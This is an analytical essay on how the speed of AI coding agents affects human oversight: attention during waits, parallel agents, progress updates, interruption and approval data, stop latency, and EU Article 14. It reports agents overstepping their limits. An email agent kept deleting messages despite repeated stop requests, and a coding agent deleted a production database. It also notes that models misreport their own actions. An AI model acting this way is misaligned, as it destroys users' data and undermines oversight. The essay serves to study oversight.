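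Still, people stayed on the agent's tab for more than half of the waits. On the first reading of Cognition's estimate, only about one person in 3,000 would still be focused after 76 seconds. The estimate probably stops being accurate well before that, because some of the people who stayed were reading the agent's code or reasoning, though others may not have been concentrating.

People's attention also depended on what they could see. People making videos saw little more than a spinner until the clip was ready, and they switched away much more than people building web tools, who could watch the code accumulate. A slow agent that shows its work may therefore keep a person's attention better than a somewhat faster one that shows nothing.

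People still had to check on the agent after leaving the page. Six participants described having to interrupt a side task to see whether the agent had stalled or needed an answer. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere". Pu and colleagues point out that people in this situation have to keep track of both tasks at once, whereas in an ordinary interruption they put one task down and pick it up later. As a result, people probably give neither task their full attention.

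These waits took up about 30% of the time with the normal interface. Each person waited an average of 3.5 times per 15-minute task, at 76 seconds per wait, for a total of about 4.4 minutes. In a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, run by the research organisation METR, waiting took up only about 4% of the time. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and video generation is slow. But if agents now take on more work per turn, what people do during the wait will affect oversight more than it did then.

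Studies of online piecework suggest why the same wait can help in one setting and fail in another. In *Now Check Your Input*, researchers made people pause before confirming data they had typed. Longer pauses made people in the laboratory more likely to check their entries, but led online workers to switch to other activities, which made the pauses less effective. *Task Lockouts Induce Crowdworkers to Switch to Other Activities* (Gould, Cox and Brumby, 2015) also reported such switching.

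A developer at her own desk is more like the online workers, with messages and other projects within reach. She has less to check during a pause than they did, because their entries were already on the screen, while an agent's work is unfinished and may change. People also switch tasks when they aren't waiting. *Diminished Control in Crowdsourcing* found that online workers switched tasks every five minutes on average, so a faster agent would remove only some of the reasons for looking away.

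### Do slow models push people into unsupervised use?

If people look away during long turns, a slow model could do most of its work unwatched. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, which announces an AI model for real-time conversation, makes the related argument that people increasingly drop out of work that still needs them because the interface doesn't accommodate them. In support, it quotes an unnamed "frontier model card", a developer's document describing a new model and its test results.

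Anthropic reports in section 7.4 of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's benefits were less clear when people used it interactively. Some found it too slow and got less value from it. Its coding ability was more apparent in long autonomous runs, and early testers said that for the first time they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours.

The passage shows that some people found the model unsuitable for close interactive work, but it does not show that others left it to work alone because it was slow. Anthropic gives no waiting times or numbers of users, and asks readers to treat the observations in that chapter as illustrative. It also says the model needed less steering than earlier ones to investigate a problem, write the code, test it and report back, so people may have stopped watching because they thought they no longer needed to.

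People who build agents that run in the background favour this second explanation. In Latent Space's podcast episode *The Age of Async Agents*, the engineer Cole Murray dates the change to December 2025. By then, new models could turn a good specification into a finished pull request with little help, so developers no longer had to guide every step. Walden Yan, Cognition's chief product officer, also credits more capable models. Devin's share of commits in Cognition's own code rose from 16% in January to 80% in March 2026. Cognition sells Devin, and its engineers are not typical users, but slowness does not easily explain such a rapid rise.

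People would probably stop using a slow agent that often failed, like the programmer who found it quicker to write code from memory than to wait for a chatbot. Most likely, slowness gives people a reason to leave an agent unattended, and greater capability makes doing so seem safe. Researchers could separate these effects by offering the same model at two speeds. If slowness matters, people using the faster version should stay and watch more often. If they leave it alone just as often, capability is the better explanation.

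A run that nobody watches can still be reviewed thoroughly afterwards, but that review may be harder. According to Anthropic, the model's mistakes can be subtler than those of earlier models and take longer to verify, and it occasionally goes beyond what the user asked. Several engineers said that their ability to verify its work had become the bottleneck. Someone who missed an early mistake in a run lasting many hours would have to find it later among all the work the model had built on it.

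Thinking Machines proposes using two models to keep people involved, even if the job takes just as long. One model stays in conversation, taking in sound, video or text and replying in sound or text, a fifth of a second at a time, while the other does the longer work in the background. The developer could ask a question or add a correction during the run and get an immediate reply, without waiting for the job to finish. This could make a slow agent easier to supervise, but the company's tests measure conversation and perception, so they don't show whether people catch more of the background model's mistakes.

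### Running several agents at once

People can also use the wait to start a second agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects practitioners' descriptions of their work. One describes running three to eight agents in a grid of terminal windows, most of them in the same folder. Another saves bigger tasks for times when he is distracted. While he wrote his comment, agents were restructuring four of his projects, and he expected each job to take one or two hours.

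How many agents a person can keep busy depends on how long they run and how much of her time each result needs. If a turn takes *t* seconds, and writing the request and reading the result take *h* seconds, the number is

*n* = 1 + *t* ÷ *h*

In the invented example, *h* is 245 seconds if she reads everything, including 20 seconds for writing the request. With the 28-second turn, *n* is 1.1, so a second agent would spend nearly all its time waiting for her. If she reads nothing, *h* falls to 20 seconds and she can keep 2.4 agents busy. Someone who keeps several quick agents busy is therefore probably not reading most of what they write.

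A developer can run several agents without reading less if each run is longer. If she spends 245 seconds on each result, she could keep three agents busy with runs of about 8 minutes, or eight agents with runs of about 29 minutes. With four agents that take one to two hours each, she would have 20 to 40 minutes for every result. That may be enough, depending on how much the agents produce. But she may not use the time for reading, since the developer in the example was writing something else.

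The formula leaves out the effort of keeping track. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. They had to keep the overall work in mind while responding to events in each session, and recover the context after interruptions. An experienced developer may cope by learning which runs need attention. One practitioner in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* said that familiarity with an agent helps him recognise when a task isn't making progress.

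Approval prompts are also more of a nuisance when a developer runs several agents. If an agent asks for permission while she is in another window, it waits until she returns. The more agents she runs, the more often this happens, and the more reason she has to choose auto-approve, which one practitioner calls "YOLO mode". Slow agents could therefore reduce oversight indirectly, even though each run gives anyone watching plenty of time to step in.

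Faster agents might reverse this. The blogger vbuckenham argues that much of the complexity in a system described by the software engineer Steve Yegge exists because his agents are slow. Yegge runs many of them so that he always has something to review or plan, and vbuckenham thinks working on one thing at a time would take less mental effort. Cerebras reports an end-to-end speedup of 5.6 times. By the formula, the same speedup on a turn of about 8 minutes would reduce the number of agents needed to keep a careful reader busy from 3 to about 1.4.

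But a developer could also respond by giving the faster agent bigger jobs, so that each turn takes as long as before. Pu and colleagues expect both changes. They predict that tasks that now take minutes will finish in seconds and tasks that now take hours will finish in minutes. After a wait of a few minutes, people would have much more to verify than they do today. They would be running the same number of agents but have less time to read each line.

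### Do progress updates help people supervise?

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress updates with 45 people from a car company. They sat in a mock-up car and gave an assistant spoken requests, such as to find a friend's address in an email and plan a charging stop on the way. The assistant finished after 26 or 45 seconds. One version acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it gave the result, while the other reported a planned step or a finding every five seconds.

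Updates raised people's average rating of the assistant's speed by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. People rated a 45-second task with updates as faster than a 26-second task without them (4.97 against 4.10). Trust rose by about 0.3 points, but the margin of error was almost wide enough to include no increase. Task load, a measure of how demanding people found the work, fell by about 4 points out of 100, mostly because they were less frustrated.

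These are mainly measures of comfort. The assistant followed a script and did the same work in both versions, so the extra trust did not reflect better performance. People also felt better able to detect and handle risks when they heard updates, but Kirmayr and colleagues did not test whether people noticed or stopped a wrong step.

The updates did give drivers information they could use to supervise the assistant. A driver who heard which address the assistant had found could object if she knew her friend had moved. A message such as "working on it" might reassure her just as well, but it would give her nothing to object to. An update helps with oversight only if the person can compare it with what she wanted and has time to act on it.

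Kirmayr and colleagues doubt that the results carry over directly to coding. Drivers listened to the assistant while looking at the road, but a developer would have to read updates while reading something else. The researchers also limit their recommendations to tasks of up to about a minute, because many minutes of updates would probably overwhelm people.

In interviews, participants said they wanted fewer updates as the assistant proved reliable, and more for unfamiliar or high-stakes requests. That is sensible for everyday use, but it could leave people with little information just when they have stopped expecting mistakes, and so with fewer chances to notice if the agent became less reliable.

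*Sidekick* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern for trust. Its experiment tested feedback for people who were doing one task while an agent used a computer to do another. With the new feedback, people felt better able to notice errors in time to intervene, but their trust ratings were similar to those in the comparison conditions. They also performed better, which the paper attributes to dealing with errors promptly, without more monitoring. This is stronger evidence of a benefit to supervision, and it shows that the benefit doesn't require higher trust.

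Pu and colleagues tested a panel called Sidecar, which was meant to engage people in the work. It listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, suggested ideas to explore, and let people ask questions without disturbing the run. The waits were about as long as before, with a median of 72 seconds, but people left the agent's tab during only 7 of 63 waits. The share of waiting time they spent on other tabs fell from 35% to 13%. Six of the 16 participants found unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One person who built a game said that without the panel, he didn't understand what the agent was doing until he saw the finished interface.

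Sidecar also doubled the median rating of mental demand, from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, whereas updates in the car had made the task feel easier. This may be because the car's updates mostly relieved uncertainty, while Sidecar's gave people choices to consider. A designer who judges progress messages by how relaxed users feel could therefore discard the ones most useful for oversight.

It is still unclear how much Sidecar improves oversight. The sessions were short, five people mentioned its novelty, and the researchers did not test how many planted faults people would catch. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. Another AI model chose what the panel displayed, so they could easily have missed a bad decision that model left out.

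As agents get faster, they have time to send fewer updates during a turn. If an agent sends one every five seconds, as in the car, it can send five in a 28-second turn but only one in a 9.2-second turn. A developer using the faster agent would have to learn about its decisions from a summary at the end, or the agent would have to stop and ask before acting on them.

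## When do people interrupt an agent or refuse its request?

In the two main sets of published usage records, people interrupt a coding agent in about 4% to 9% of turns. One set also counts corrections made after a turn ends, which are far more common than interruptions. Both sets record ordinary use, so they show when people step in but not how a faster agent would change that.

### Four ways to step in

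During an agent's turn, a person can press a key to stop it, send a message that it reads before the turn ends, leave a message for it to read afterward, or refuse an approval prompt.

According to Anthropic, pressing Esc in Claude Code interrupts the response so that the user can type again. Pressing it twice opens a menu for going back to an earlier point in the session. *Get an agent back on track*, a help page for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, recommends "Stop and Send" when the agent shouldn't continue at all, and "Steer with Message" when its current actions are safe but its approach is wrong. A steered agent finishes the tool call in progress and then reads the correction. Kiro, another coding tool, also delivers such a message at the next safe point, without interrupting the current action.

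A queued message starts a new turn after the current one ends. That suits a follow-up task, such as adding unit tests, but a queued correction arrives after the agent has already made the mistake. Queueing is the default in GitHub's developer kit for its Copilot agent, but in Copilot's command-line version, GitHub treats everything a user types during a task as steering. A developer who switches between tools could easily think the agent has read her correction when the correction is still in the queue.

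| Control | When it takes effect | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before the action, while the agent waits | That action and everything after it |
| Steering message | After the current tool call | The rest of the turn |
| Stop command | When the software cancels the request | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet |
| Queued message | After the turn | The next turn only |

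Of these, only the approval prompt doesn't depend on the person noticing something in time. Copilot's command-line version also lets users correct the agent at the prompt by adding feedback when they refuse a request.

To steer an agent during a turn, a person needs time to type a correction. Ten words take 15 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. In the invented 28-second turn, the developer must notice the problem within 13 seconds for the agent to read her message before it finishes. In the 9.2-second turn, she can't finish typing in time even if she starts at once, so her message becomes an ordinary request for the next turn. OpenAI designed Codex-Spark so that people could redirect it as it works, but on short turns they will probably press stop or wait for the result.

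### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

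The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Many of those turns may need no intervention, so this isn't necessarily neglect.

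Anthropic used its Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

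The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic found that on complex tasks the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or poorly timed.

Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved less often in difficult work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

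### Do experienced users watch more closely?

A small calculation helps to test Anthropic's interpretation. Suppose that people interrupt a share *a* of turns in auto-approved sessions and a share *m* in the rest, and that experience changes only how often they choose auto-approve. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

For the move to auto-approve to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approve sessions (*a*) and 1% in other sessions (*m*). That gap seems too large, so the move probably explains only part of the rise. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would settle the question, but Anthropic's post does not give them.

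Experienced users may also interrupt more turns because each turn contains more steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a request led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when they seemed to be an expert. If each action were equally likely to be interrupted, that difference alone would raise the interruption rate from 5% of turns to 12%, more than the rise Anthropic saw.

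When the study compared similar tasks and users, the number of actions grew by only 9% per level on a five-level scale of task expertise. Over the whole scale, actions increased by about 41%, enough to raise the interruption rate from 5% to 7%, or half the observed rise. These figures are a rough guide because expertise at a task differs from experience with Claude Code. Still, experienced users may be interrupting more turns while letting more actions pass between interruptions.

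Selection could also explain some of the rise. The data on experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the post appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Casual users appear only in the early part of the curve, so the figures partly compare different people. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings make newcomers more likely to approve each step.

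More interruptions don't always mean better oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Anthropic did not analyse response speed as a cause of any of this, and its post does not compare interruption rates for short and long turns. The post mentions fast mode only in a footnote, to explain why turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy.

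People might interrupt a faster agent less often even if they watched it just as closely. If the extra speed eliminated every interruption in the "slow, hanging or excessive" group, an interruption rate of 9% would fall to about 7.5%. If a person were equally likely to press stop in each second, cutting a turn from 28 seconds to 9.2 would lower the chance of an interruption from 9% to about 3%.

### Corrections after the turn

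*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using nearly 18,000 coding sessions from 589 developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire and published the logs with their code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the interruption figures cover only those.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
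| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% to 9%, by experience | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent asked for clarification | More than users interrupted | About 3% |
| Turns after which users pushed back | Not reported | 46% |

The two studies differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often, perhaps because the researchers counted different things. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses Claude Code's dedicated question tool. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of a reply. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is broader and includes requests for credentials and test results.

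Baumann and colleagues use "pushback" to mean a message after the agent's turn that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Pushback was about ten times as common as interruption. In one case, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. In one interruption, a user had asked for an update to a README file, which introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

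The 46% figure is less certain than the interruption rate because a small AI model labelled which messages were pushback. Its labels matched human judgement in 79 of 100 test cases. Even with a large error, pushback would still be much more common than interruption.

People can still correct a fast agent after its turn, however short the turn was, but this works only if they can see that something is wrong and the agent hasn't done anything irreversible. People pushed back 74% of the time when a request was about the visible parts of an application. That tied for the highest rate of any topic, with a group of requests that came mostly from Entire's own project. People probably push back most when they can see the fault on the screen.

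Security flaws are harder to see. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code with sessions in which people and the agent both contributed. Users pushed back about equally often in both, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The projects may have differed in other ways, and one rule about build settings produced a third of the warnings. Even so, frequent pushback doesn't guarantee that people catch hidden faults.

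Developers interrupted and pushed back at a fairly steady rate from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% to over 50%. They did so more often when they had asked the agent to write code than when they had asked it to explain or test code. Turns were also longer for writing requests, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 3.5, so again it is hard to tell whether the kind of task or the length of the turn explains the difference.

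These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own code. The logs also leave out sessions in which people abandoned all of the agent's work. Some of those probably ended with an interruption, so the true interruption rate could be higher.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* looked at longer runs, using Claude Code records from the company's customers. It classified a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for 30% of the time or less. Only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because a person would have to be active for more than 27 minutes of a 90-minute turn for it not to count as low supervision. Jellyfish also can't distinguish an interruption from a message that only adds information.

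### Refusing a plan or a permission

Many interruptions come just as the agent finishes a plan. In plan mode, Claude Code writes a plan before it edits anything, then calls the ExitPlanMode tool when it is ready to begin. That tool accounted for only 0.1% of all tool calls, but Baumann and colleagues found that it was the last one called in 14.7% of interrupted turns. They conclude that users often redirect the agent before it changes any code.

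The published counts suggest that people stopped Claude Code at around a third of its finished plans. This rough estimate assumes that Claude Code accounted for the same share of requests as of sessions. In that case, users interrupted it about 7,100 times, including about 1,040 times at a plan, and the records contain 2,966 finished plans. Some of the 1,040 were probably refusals of the plan that the logs recorded as interruptions.

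By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic says that approving so many prompts leads over time to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve prompts without reading them carefully, though they may well do so. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are for actions she wouldn't want. If she reads them all carefully and refuses only those 20, she approves 98%. A colleague who refuses 70 at random approves 93%, but on average stops only one or two of the unwanted actions. A third developer who refuses all 20, plus 50 harmless ones out of caution, also approves 93%. The rate mostly reflects how often the agent asks for something reasonable.

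Measuring fatigue would require knowing which requests people should have refused and how many of those they approved. Approving more of them after a long run of prompts than at the start of the day would be strong evidence of fatigue. Shorter decision times would be weaker evidence, because people also get quicker at recognising familiar commands. Anthropic gives neither figure. The 93% also leaves out everyone on full auto-approve, some of whom may have chosen it because they were tired of the prompts.

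The earlier example included only one approval prompt, so it may understate how much prompts slow a fast agent down. About 62% of the tool calls in the SWE-chat data ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic found an average of about ten actions per request. A user who had allowed nothing in advance might therefore see six prompts per request. At 5 seconds each, the prompts would add 30 seconds, so the invented example's slow turn would take 58 seconds and its fast turn 39. With auto-approve, the slow agent would finish in 28 seconds, so this user would save more time by turning approvals off than by paying for speed. Many users allow routine commands permanently and see fewer prompts.

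Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because that creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer obstacles, but its argument is reasonable if people approve long runs of prompts without reading them. People interrupt at a high rate when the agent presents a plan, which suggests asking for approval less often, at points where a person can judge a whole course of action. A plan is also easier to read than a series of shell commands, and the agent's speed doesn't shorten the time available to read it. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, so dangerous actions may still need a separate prompt.

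### A model that perceives the user while it acts

Steering messages wait because most models receive no new input while they generate a response. The interaction model that Thinking Machines announced in May 2026 avoids this by alternating 200-millisecond slices of input and output in a single sequence, so the model receives what a person says even while it is speaking. Most other real-time systems rely on a separate component to guess when the user has finished talking.

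On FD-bench, a benchmark of spoken conversation, Thinking Machines' new model took an average of 0.40 seconds to respond when its turn came. Rival systems took between 0.57 and 2.14 seconds. A later version of the benchmark plays recorded speech in which the user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, and checks how the model behaves. The new model scored 77.8 and the best rival scored 54.3. Thinking Machines ran these tests itself, and they don't measure how people supervise agents.

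For supervision, the gain in response time is small compared with the time a person needs to notice a mistake. Speaking corrections instead of typing them may help more. A ten-word correction takes 4 seconds to say at 150 words a minute and 15 seconds to type, so the developer could finish saying it within a 9.2-second turn if she noticed the problem in the first 5 seconds.

The correction would still have to reach the separate background model that does the longer work. The two models share their context, but Thinking Machines doesn't report how soon a spoken objection changes the background model's work. The company says very long sessions need careful management, because continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's context. Its larger models are too slow to run this way for now, so the model that listens to the developer may be less capable than the agent she wants to correct.

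## Can a person stop a fast agent in time?

To stop an agent, a person has to notice a sign of trouble, decide to intervene and give the command, and the software then has to halt the agent. If all this takes *T* seconds from the moment the sign appears, and the agent acts every *a* seconds, then

further actions ≈ *T* ÷ *a*

Suppose *T* is 6 seconds. An agent that acts every 10 seconds will usually complete at most one more action, while one that acts every half second will complete about 12. The table repeats the calculation for a person who needs 20 seconds because she was looking elsewhere, and for one who needs 3 minutes because the first attempts to stop the agent fail.

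| Time to stop | Acts every 10 s | Acts every 3 s | Acts every 1 s | Acts every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0 or 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 minutes | 18 | 60 | 180 | 360 |

A faster agent also makes more mistakes per minute, even if it is just as accurate. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) cites the engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who describes how a system that gets 95% of steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. At that accuracy, one step in 20 is wrong on average. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would then make an error every 200 seconds, while one that acts every half second would make an error every 10 seconds. A person watching the faster agent would barely have time to deal with one error before the next.

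The number of actions matters less than whether anyone can reverse them. A developer who uses version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, can undo twelve unwanted edits with one command. One action that erases the only copy of a database does more damage than all twelve. The formula also leaves out the action that first alerted her. If that action did the harm, stopping the agent immediately afterwards cannot prevent it.

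To prevent an irreversible first action, a person needs an approval prompt or another warning at least *T* seconds ahead. With auto-approve on, a command may appear on the screen only as it starts to run.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue directs alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. On 23 February 2026, she described how an agent was deleting her email while she tried to stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini and controlled through a messaging app.

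Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. Goldman reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction.

Willison describes screenshots in which the Meta AI director asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. She then ran to the Mac mini, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

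Yue could see what was happening because the commands appeared in the chat. According to a comment in one of them, it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for emails on a list to keep. She asked for an explanation and objected about a minute later. The rest of the delay occurred because the stop procedure didn't work.

Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already had a built-in stop message, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The message was the word "stop", and none of hers consisted of that word alone. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) for the version numbered 24 February list "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" as newly recognised commands. The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. Earlier versions probably passed these phrases to the model as ordinary conversation.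 The new version still recognises a command only if it is the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything", which she sent at 6:02, might not have worked there either.

By default, OpenClaw now treats most messages sent during a run as steering. According to its guide to the feature, these messages don't abort tools that are already running, but a separate setting makes the newest message abort the run. The default may have been different in February.

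A slower agent would have issued fewer commands in those three minutes, so Yue would probably have lost fewer emails. But the benefit might have been small, because one command can delete hundreds of messages, and slower text generation doesn't slow a command that is already running. A stop command that worked at 6:01 would have helped more.

How much she lost is unclear. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case as an attempt to delete emails. The command referred to the trash, and email services often let people restore messages from there for a while.

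### A database in April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which held customers' bookings. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials.

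To fix this, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, with a single API call. Railway did not ask for confirmation. Crane wrote that the deletion took 9 seconds. The volume held both the production data and the recent backups.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the missing data was eventually recovered, but warns that some details come from the agent's own explanation. Models can give convincing but wrong accounts of their actions.

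It isn't clear whether anyone was watching, or what the 9 seconds covered. If they covered everything from the credential problem to the deletion, a person who needed 6 seconds to stop the agent would have had to see the warning sign in the first 3. If they covered only the call to Railway, pressing stop in Cursor probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because Railway would already have had the request.

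An agent three times slower might have taken 27 seconds over the whole sequence, long enough for an attentive person to step in if she knew the command was dangerous. The agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, and The Verge reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed such a deletion. A developer who believed the command affected only test data could have read it slowly and still let it run. More time would probably not have saved the database unless the screen had also shown what the volume contained.

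The two cases therefore give only limited support to the claim that speed prevents oversight. Yue recognised the danger but had no working way to stop the agent from her phone. At PocketOS, a single action did all the damage, and the people responsible didn't know such an action was possible. News coverage also favours dramatic failures, so these cases don't show how often people stop an agent in time.

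### How quickly people take over from a machine

Research on automated driving gives a better idea of how long *T* might be. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from an alert or a hazard to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times under different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

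Most of the studies compared drivers under two conditions, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate what makes people slower:

| Condition | Compared with | Average delay added |
|---|---|---|
| Visual alert only | Alert with sound | 1.41 s |
| More time before the hazard | Less time | 1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | Not using one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
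| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 s |
| No alert | Any alert | 0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s |

The figures for sound and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. How much an alert helps is also uncertain. In Zhang's comparison, an alert saved about a fifth of the average take-over time, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7%.

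Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time. In one study they braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while in another they took an average of 19.8 seconds to respond to a one-minute countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain that people who aren't rushed check their mirrors and settle into position first. An earlier review they cite found that drivers with more time also took over better, and that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. If developers behave similarly, a slower agent would give them time to make better decisions, and they would spend some of that time understanding the situation.

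Average response times can make the risk look smaller than it is, because accidents depend on the slowest responses. Some studies left out drivers who never responded, which lowers the average. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may feel less urgency because a crash can't hurt them.

Most differences between reading code and driving make *T* longer. An automated car can sound an alarm when it reaches a limit it was designed to recognise, but an agent that has misunderstood a request usually gives no alarm, because nothing in its record marks the step as a mistake. A driver can also recognise a stopped car at a glance, while a developer has to read a command and work out what it will do. Reading the 17-word comment about trashing old emails takes about 4 seconds at 240 words a minute, which is longer than the average take-over even before the developer decides what to do.

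In other ways the developer's task is easier than the driver's, because she only has to press a key, not steer safely through traffic, and she can often repair the damage afterwards. Six seconds is therefore a reasonable guess for someone who is watching closely and understands what she sees, but it is much too short for someone who has switched to another window or picked up her phone, as many participants in Pu and colleagues' studies did while they waited.

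These findings suggest that an agent could play an alert sound before it deletes anything, then wait long enough for the person to look. The driving studies support the alert, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would help developers catch harmful commands. Developers would probably learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, requires a way to interrupt some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which left this article's wording unchanged. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

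- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The amendments did change when these duties begin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent or email assistant is not high-risk just because it acts quickly. Even if the article had already applied, it would not clearly have covered the incidents involving Yue's inbox or PocketOS's database.

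Article 14 doesn't limit how long a system may take to stop or set a minimum time for a person to react. A system could have a stop button and still finish its work before anyone pressed it. However, a regulator could reasonably argue that people can't oversee a system effectively if they never have time to intervene. On that reading, the provider of a very fast agent might have to make it pause before risky steps. The duty isn't in force yet, so regulators or courts won't settle the point for some time.

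Stopping an agent "in a safe state" can also lengthen stop latency, because the software may have to finish or reverse the current step first. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, cutting it off halfway could leave some records in both places and others in neither. Designers can avoid some of these problems by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

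For one use, remote biometric identification, the law makes the organisation using the system wait for human confirmation instead of relying on someone to stop the system. When the system picks someone out, for instance from a camera image, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The system's speed therefore doesn't matter, though a careless confirmation would still let a mistake through.

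### Limits set in advance

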